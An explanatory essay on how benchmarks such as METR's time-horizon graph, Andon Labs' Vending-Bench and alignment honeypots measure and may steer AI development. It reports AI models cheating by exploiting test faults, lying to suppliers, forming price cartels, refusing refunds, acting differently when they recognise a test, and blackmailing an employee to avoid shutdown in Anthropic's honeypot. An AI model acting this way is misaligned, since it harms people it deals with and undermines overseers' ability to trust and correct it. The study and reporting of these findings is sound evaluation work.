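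Suppose a model has a 60-minute horizon and a slope $\beta$ of 0.7. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than an hour, so the predicted chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{1.4})$, or about 20%. For a two-hour task it is 33%. For a 15-minute task it is 80%, so the model's 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the graph, explains why METR measured task length. Agents seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together, and the time humans took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The parts of a long task also have to be connected. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could split them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes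 another fault.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can run alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the material, so an employee who knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

A model's success rate can vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

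The figure applies only to the kind of work METR tested. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits, one of the original study's main authors reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The same author also warned against giving a model every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a horizon at 99% success, because that would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

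### From 50 minutes to no reliable figure

The original study, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. It found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. At that rate, by about 2030 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of work.

In January 2026, METR repeated the measurements with more tasks and new testing software. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means that horizons grew about sevenfold a year instead of four- to fivefold. Estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The models themselves had not changed, so the estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks and software.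 In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

By then the intervals around the estimates had become very wide. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but doesn't take the number literally. The set has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

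| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | June 2026 | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | over 270 h | – |

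METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. METR reported in June 2026 that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but it didn't consider any of its three results robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

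The trend is more robust than any single estimate of the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

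METR has since added longer and more open-ended work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress has become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't find any of these evaluations useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

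METR now relies less on the full set of software tasks for its reports on new models. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on one exercise in training a small language model efficiently and on information from Anthropic.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the graph with newer data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of capabilities; METR didn't measure them directly. Even so, gaps this large suggest that the graph is a poor guide to how much ordinary work a company can hand over to AI.

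### The charge that the graph speeds up AI

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay from June 2026, makes the case against publishing the graph. Its author had made one of METR's tasks and later felt "less proud" of having worked on such tests. The author grants that the graph helps safety researchers plan and probably informs governments. But the most influential articles citing it don't seem to emphasize safety more than other writing about advanced AI does. The Atlantic used it in an article on whether AI is an economic bubble. A New York Times article reported that optimists cited it as proof that human-level AI was near, while worriers cited it as proof of coming disaster.

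*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) gives most weight to an article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm. In January 2026 they wrote that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling and concluded that agents should reliably complete a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. Two months earlier, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon had called the graph "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend".

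METR's evidence doesn't support forecasts that far ahead. The January 2026 note for METR points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that last months require people to work together. It's therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. An AI system with that horizon might need as much feedback from a manager as a person does, or none. If investors are acting on the graph, some are probably relying on a stronger claim than METR made.

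The essay then compares the graph with Moore's law, the trend in transistor counts that chipmakers came to treat as a schedule. In 2000 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". He reasoned that any company that moved more slowly would fall behind, so everyone invested enough to keep up. The METR graph could work the same way without anyone training on METR's tasks. Investors would only have to expect the trend to continue and pay for the chips and staff needed to sustain it. The essay's author also believes AI companies deliberately aim for longer horizons, but offers no evidence.

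Sequoia's article shows that prominent investors used the graph to argue for betting on agents, but not that they would have invested less without it, since people often look for a chart to support a decision they have already made. The essay also claims that the graph probably increased venture funding overall, which assumes that venture capitalists copy one another. That's plausible, but nobody has estimated how much money was involved.

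### Replies from METR and from an AI company

A similar complaint in an online discussion was that long tasks related to AI research were about the last thing safety-minded people should want companies to optimise. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and openly aim for it, but that most of the public doesn't know this. On this view, the graph is mainly useful for showing people outside the companies that this goal could be technically feasible within a few years. The researcher accepted that any such measure would create some hype but still thought the project had done much more good than harm.

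The graph has reached people who advise governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of research on AI capabilities and risks.

The METR researcher also described what we should see if the graph's main effect were to drive investment in self-improving AI:

- AI companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents.
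- Business customers would choose between models by their time horizons.
- Published or leaked company plans would set targets, such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

The researcher argued that none of this seems to be happening. The absence of the first sign is some evidence, because METR would know if companies were asking it for advice. The absence of the third is weaker evidence, because companies rarely publish their plans and few plans leak. All three signs also concern a strong version of the charge, that the graph was the main reason for the investment. The graph could have raised investment somewhat without necessarily producing any of them.

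The researcher also doubted the comparison with Moore's law. Chipmakers probably moved faster because they could plan for the next generation of chips, and it's much harder to plan for the next time horizon. A chip company can turn a target into a size for each component, but nobody knows exactly which changes to a model will double its horizon. An AI company also couldn't tell whether it was on schedule from an estimate as imprecise as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This is a good reason to doubt that developers use the graph as a timetable. It matters less for investors, who can spend more because the trend is rising even if they don't know how developers will sustain it.

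In the same discussion, an employee of a leading AI company wrote that outsiders exaggerate how much these companies care about benchmarks. The employee argued that the companies have hundreds of millions of users, and that a typical user choosing between two products doesn't know or care about the scores. The employee said the company had reasons to care about long tasks, and about AI research in particular, but that those reasons were unrelated to METR's benchmark.

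That fits what happened with SWE-bench, where companies wanted agents they could sell. But it's one person's comment, and employees of AI companies have some reason to deny that they chase scores. The comment also addresses only what the company chooses to train, and it may be true even if the graph helped the company raise the money for that training.

### How METR tries to limit the effect

METR has made several choices that may reduce the pressure to compete. The METR researcher listed these:

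- The original graph and the current website don't colour the models by company.
- METR doesn't publish a leaderboard.
- It keeps many of its tasks private, though mostly to stop models from learning the answers.
- The paper discusses risks in several places.
- METR has added caveats and follow-up studies.

METR also tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR left these gaps because its staff had limited time, not to discourage competition, but they make the page less useful for ranking companies.

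These measures probably don't help much. Anyone can see which model is highest on the graph, and a company can mention its own position. Private tasks protect better against direct training, but METR has published descriptions of many of them. None of the measures affects investors who look only at how steeply the line rises.

The researcher mentioned stronger options, including publishing results less often, publicizing them less and deliberately making the benchmark worse. None seemed appealing at the time, though the researcher thought this might change.

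METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raises a related problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

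### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original study had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and six of those took more than two hours. Most of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, according to public descriptions.

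Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks between one and two hours long, but on none of those between two and four hours. Those failures pulled the fitted curve down, so its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, even though it succeeded more than half the time on somewhat longer tasks. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have been avoiding cybersecurity training because of the risk of misuse. If so, part of the result reflected the company's caution rather than a limit on how long its model could keep working.

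A developer who wanted a higher figure could therefore buy or generate training examples on the same topics, and one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably. The critique doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and says companies probably had other reasons for such training. It notes that OpenAI had openly said it was improving its Codex coding models in these areas. But it concludes that METR "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on", and that the trend is therefore unlikely to hold for other kinds of work.

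METR's staff accepted some of this and disputed the rest. One suspicion in the critique was that the exponential trend came from the choice of a logistic curve. A METR employee tried a different curve and still got an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly across doublings in length while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each equal gain in score therefore moves the horizon up by about the same number of doublings.

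One of the study's authors agreed that the shortage of tasks was among the method's main limitations. In a January 2026 note written soon afterwards, the same author defended only the long-run trend. The tasks take from seconds to many hours, a range of about 10,000-fold, so even a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes the long-run rate. This is a reasonable defence of the trend since 2019. It is less help for judging whether progress sped up in 2025, because that depends on the longer tasks, most of which have no measured human times.

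The note also acknowledges that the overlap with companies' training is hard to avoid. If a program can grade a task, a developer can turn the task into a training environment, and companies train heavily on such environments. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR would have to build graded tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies build for themselves, which a small nonprofit is unlikely to manage for long.

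### Why the overlap hides the cause

METR chose software and AI research tasks because a system that could do them might automate AI development. Companies train on similar tasks to sell coding agents and to get help with their own research. They would have chosen much the same tasks without METR.

The companies may also influence the test. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Its staff have to guess how models will improve, so the tasks partly reflect what the companies are already working toward.

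Horizons had been growing since 2019, and there were signs of faster growth in 2024, before METR published anything about time horizons, so the graph didn't start the trend. Growth was faster still after the original paper. According to the January 2026 note, horizons increased about sixfold in the following nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The graph may have contributed to this, but companies were also doing more reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks in this period, as the history of SWE-bench shows, and that alone could explain the faster growth.

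METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, though with very different starting points. This is some evidence that companies didn't train narrowly for METR's tasks, because narrow training should have made horizons grow much faster on those tasks than elsewhere. It doesn't rule out that the graph sped up progress by attracting investment, since more money for chips and staff would probably improve models at many things at once.

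The gap between METR's figures and real work is harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. Companies would get this result if they trained for METR's test, but also if they ignored it completely, because real tasks often have unclear goals and depend on knowledge that isn't written down.

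Company plans or investors' internal memos from before and after March 2025 could help settle the question, but none are public. For now, the graph seems more likely to have influenced investors than AI companies' decisions about what to train. Sequoia's partners cited it as a reason to bet on agents, whereas the companies already had strong commercial reasons to build them.

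## Vending-Bench: a test of staying coherent over a long run

Vending-Bench is a simulation in which an AI agent tries to make money from a vending machine. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems for safety, released it in February 2025. METR's longest tasks are hard even for skilled people, but running a vending machine consists almost entirely of easy tasks, such as ordering drinks, filling the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. The hard part for an agent is to keep doing them sensibly for thousands of steps.

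### Why Andon Labs chose a vending machine

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in San Francisco in 2023. According to IntuitionLabs, they wanted to prepare for a future in which AI agents run entire businesses without human supervision.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) begin *Vending-Bench* by asking why language models could match experts in many academic subjects but had not taken over much office work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that the models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to stay on track through a long job. METR had found that extra time helped models much less than it helped people, but it had tested them on very complex AI research. If every step is simple, an agent that fails is more likely to have lost track of the job than to have met a step it couldn't do.

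The founders also had a safety reason for building the test. They treated earning money as a potentially dangerous capability, because in many scenarios where an AI system does serious harm, it first has to acquire money. They acknowledged that developers who optimised for the test might "unintentionally advance the very capabilities" it was meant to give warning of. They published it anyway, because they thought being unprepared when those capabilities arrived was the greater risk.

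### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and GPT-4o writes their replies using real information about each company. The agent can't operate the machine directly, so it gives instructions to a second AI agent, which stands in for a human helper and can stock the machine, change prices and collect cash.

A formula replaces the customers. For each product, GPT-4o chooses normal daily sales $b$, a reference price $p_0$ and an elasticity $\varepsilon$, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. At price $p$, a day's sales are roughly

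$$q = b\left(1 + \varepsilon\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)m,$$

where $m$ adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer. If $\varepsilon$ is −1.5, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales by 30%. The simulation then adds some random noise.

The agent sees only the most recent part of its history. To remember anything older, it has to write notes and look them up. The first version gave it a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that finds notes by similarity of meaning.

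Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, based partly on the company's experience running real vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven of them in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. The table compares the two versions of the test. Its information on the second version's limit on visible history comes from a summary titled *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

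| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | Up to 2,000 messages | One simulated year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| History the agent can see | 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in most runs | 69,000 tokens |
| Memory aids | Scratchpad, labelled entries, searchable database | Improved notes and reminders |
| Added difficulties | – | Dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, supplier failures, refund demands |
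| Score | Cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock | Bank balance at the end |

In both versions, a run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for more than about ten days in a row. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

### Early failures

In the first paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and a person who played once for five hours finished with $844. The other seven models averaged less than the person, and four of them lost money. Even Sonnet's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

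Most failures began with the same small mistake of assuming an order had arrived before it had. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again that evening, but the agents tended to conclude that something had gone badly wrong, and they rarely recovered.

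In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave it one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action without using the tool that would carry it out. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash started to narrate its own situation as a story, but recovered after it noticed the date on an old email.

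Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full context window, the text a model can hold at once, did not explain the failures. They compared the day each model's visible history reached its limit with the day it stopped making sales. Across nine models, the correlation between the two was only 0.167.

That correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days to fill its window, it would be about 0.8. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove much, because an agent that sends more messages per simulated day will both fill its window and run out of messages on an earlier day.

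A small experiment better supports the paper's conclusion. Vending-Bench tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of visible history, and the model did worse with more history. Results varied a lot between runs, so that ranking may not be reliable, but there was no sign that a bigger window would have fixed the problem. The agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary on its scratchpad every day but never reread one.

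### From $2,200 to $16,500

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 roughly doubled Sonnet's result on the first version, with a net worth of $4,694.15, according to PPC Land. Scores on the second version aren't comparable with these because the runs are longer and the suppliers are less honest.

Futurism reported that on version 2, Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the successive record-holders and found that the top balance had been rising by about $822 a month. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484.

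Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the same report, with $9,628, although it leads many other benchmarks. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained poorly, and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. It also recognised that it was in a test and recalled details of the original paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. Andon Labs thinks this reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score.

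### How companies used the score

xAI showed the result at Grok 4's launch. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, quotes Elon Musk joking about how to pay for the company's chips: "We just need a million vending machines and make $4.7 billion a year."

In its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu), Google cites "topping the leaderboard on Vending-Bench 2" as evidence that the model plans ahead more reliably. Google suggests that customers will benefit when the model books services or organises their email.

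Anthropic has worked with Andon Labs on a real vending machine and included the company's findings in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. According to the podcast notes for Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs is the only outside evaluator with its own section in the card. That suggests Anthropic took the test seriously, but it doesn't show that Anthropic advertised a high score.

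### Whether the test encouraged better memory

In its post, Google credits the Vending-Bench result to deeper reasoning and steadier use of tools, and mentions no new memory feature. The post doesn't support the idea that developers built memory tools with Vending-Bench in mind, even though better memory seems likely to help in running a business for a year.

The timing doesn't support it either. The models in the first paper could already accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, far more than the simulation provided. Andon Labs also built its searchable database with an existing OpenAI model.

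Developers had many other reasons to work on memory. Coding agents can work for hours, and they produce more text than a model can use effectively at once. A customer who returns to a project after a week doesn't want to explain it again. OpenAI was already selling companies the memory features that later raised its ARC-AGI-3 score.

A developer also couldn't raise its model's Vending-Bench score with its own memory product or a longer context window, because Andon Labs supplies the scaffold and note-taking tools and cuts off older history at the same point for every model. Instead, the developer would have to train the model to take useful notes and consult them. If Vending-Bench has influenced work on memory at all, it has probably done so through training.

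Training directly on the simulation would be expensive. A simulated year of Vending-Bench takes thousands of messages and ends in a single number, whereas a SWE-bench problem is usually a short repair that clearly passes or fails. At public prices, one Vending-Bench run costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A developer could train on shorter business simulations, but Fable 5.2's twelfth place suggests that Anthropic, at least, hasn't put much effort into raising this score.

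### What a profit score leaves out

The instructions for version 2 tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A lie that gets a lower price therefore raises the score, and the score includes no penalty for lying.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an example. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused its request for $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

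Agents in the Arena can also fix prices. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a game in which three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to promise to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. It undercut them while still making 64 cents a bottle, one cent less than at the agreed minimum.

The table sets some models' average balances from solo runs beside the conduct that Andon Labs reported.

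| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
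| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

Astra's result shows that a model can score very well without lying. Lying might still raise a model's score, since Astra may have done well simply because it is better at business. A fairer comparison would be to run the same model many times, with and without an instruction to be honest. Opus 5.5's refusal to collude can't explain its lower balance, because these balances come from solo runs, with no rivals to collude with.

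The danger would be greater if a developer used the final balance as a training reward, because training would then reinforce whatever the model did in its more profitable runs, including any lies that helped. There is no sign that a developer has done this with Vending-Bench, but many companies will want agents that make money and may train them with similar rewards.

Fable 5.2's suspicions make its conduct in the simulation a poorer guide to its conduct in a real shop. A model that thinks its suppliers are imaginary may see no harm in deceiving them, and might treat real ones better. It might also behave unusually well because it thinks somebody is checking.

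### Where Andon Labs reports misconduct

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Andon Labs publishes its findings about the models' conduct in blog posts, with quotations from their emails and notes.

The ranking table lists only each model's average balance and margin of error, so it shows that GPT-6 Sol nearly matches Astra, but not that one of them lied and the other didn't. Epoch AI takes the results on its *Vending-Bench 2* page from that leaderboard and also uses the average balance as the headline score. Google's launch post mentioned only the returns.

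News readers are more likely to hear about the misconduct, because it makes a better story. Futurism covered Opus 4.6's price-fixing as well as its score, and the trade magazine Vending Times ran the headline *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This coverage may give companies some reason to improve their models' behaviour, but a developer comparing systems by rank could easily miss the misconduct.

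Other researchers have since built simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and most of these also score agents mainly by money. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates vending at several sites, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so it also measures separate parts of the agent's work. These measurements could help explain a high balance, but an agent can do every part of the job efficiently and still be dishonest.

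Andon Labs has kept profit as the goal in its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI systems invent businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026 the page listed 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and had each lost between $18 and $503. These results are early, but they are far below the profits in the simulation. The customers are real, so an agent that lies to increase its profit could now cheat actual people.

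## Alignment tests used as training targets

Andon Labs reports a model's lies and price-fixing separately from its Vending-Bench score. An alignment evaluation instead scores the model's conduct. The evaluator puts the model in a situation where it could do something wrong and counts how often it does.

In a well-known test from Anthropic, an AI agent that handles a company's email finds out that an employee is about to shut it down and that the same employee is having an affair. The agent fails if it uses the affair to blackmail the employee. Evaluators call such a situation a honeypot because it contains a temptation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail, and developers have since trained models to behave better in similar situations.

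### What the tests demand of an agent

The blackmail test takes little skill, because the agent only has to read some emails and send a few. An agent earns nothing for finishing a longer job or needing less help, and one that did nothing would pass. The test is meant for developers who are building agents, but it gives them no reason to make those agents more capable or more independent. Many similar tests are like this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour as "safety-only". A benchmark that also checked whether the agent did its job would demand more skill.

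Some alignment tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises these tests. One test casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. An agent at work, by contrast, gets a long stream of messages and files, has to notice the important facts itself, and can do many things that nobody listed for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, but if they are right, training a model on such questions may improve its answers without changing what it does as an agent.

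Alignment tests steer conduct, while SWE-bench and the other autonomy tests steer capability. Safety evaluators usually want developers to improve conduct, so they welcome this steering if it works, but it's hard to tell whether it does. Customers will soon notice if a coding agent can fix only the kind of bug it practised on. But if a model has learned not to blackmail people and would still sabotage a rival's research, ordinary use may not reveal it for a long time, and other tests may miss it too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% look only for kinds of harm that their designers had specified in advance.

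### Safety scores that rose with capability

An older worry was that safety scores would improve even if developers did nothing about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. To see how easily this could happen, they checked whether more capable models also scored higher on safety benchmarks.

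They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

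$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij} w_j.$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on $c$ with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match exactly and around zero if they are unrelated.

Two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench behaved like another capability test, and Chatbot Arena nearly did. Both also correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could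 expect to climb either ranking by training a bigger model.

These two tests reward answers that people like, and people like competent answers. The result is weaker evidence about honeypots, where a more capable model has no obvious advantage. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing would also have one.

Researchers still cite the finding, but newer results on how models behave differ from it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment among an original set of 21 models. The correlation was 0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 for all 40 together. Models of similar capability also differed widely in safety, with scores of 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis*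 mentions early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more. If capability no longer explains much of the difference in safety between models, each company's training choices probably explain more of it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would be harder to misuse in this way. One group of people would attempt a stand-in for a harmful task with an AI model, another group would attempt it without one, and the first group's performance would be divided by the second's. A result of 5 would mean that the model made people five times as effective. More capable models would tend to look less safe on this measure, so a company could hardly advertise greater capability as safety progress. But the measure covers only what a model lets people do, so an evaluator would still need honeypots to find out how the model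 acts by itself.

### Anthropic's experiments with blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on training toward an alignment test. It examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail and what kind of training would stop it.

They concluded that the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, with too few examples of an agent using tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models therefore fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misconduct, which suggests that later training did not cause it.

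Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so neither could have memorised it. For the main comparison, Kutasov and colleagues averaged Sonnet 4's results over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, it did one of these things 22% of the time.

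They first trained the model on scenarios like those in the test, which they call "an obvious first step". They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude behaved well and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The rate of misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every example showed an AI refusing to act unethically in a very similar situation.

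Next, Kutasov and colleagues kept the same kind of scenario and improved the responses. Claude wrote the examples with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and reject deception, which the researchers removed before training. The new responses tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, while earlier ones had often just ignored it. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

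The third approach used conversations that looked much less like the test. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation. The table compares the results.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in honeypots |
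|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the honeypots alone, apart from the cost. But Anthropic also has an automated assessment that checks for a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on that assessment, while the model trained on ethical advice had the best overall result. Without the assessment, Anthropic could easily have concluded that writing more honeypots had solved the problem.

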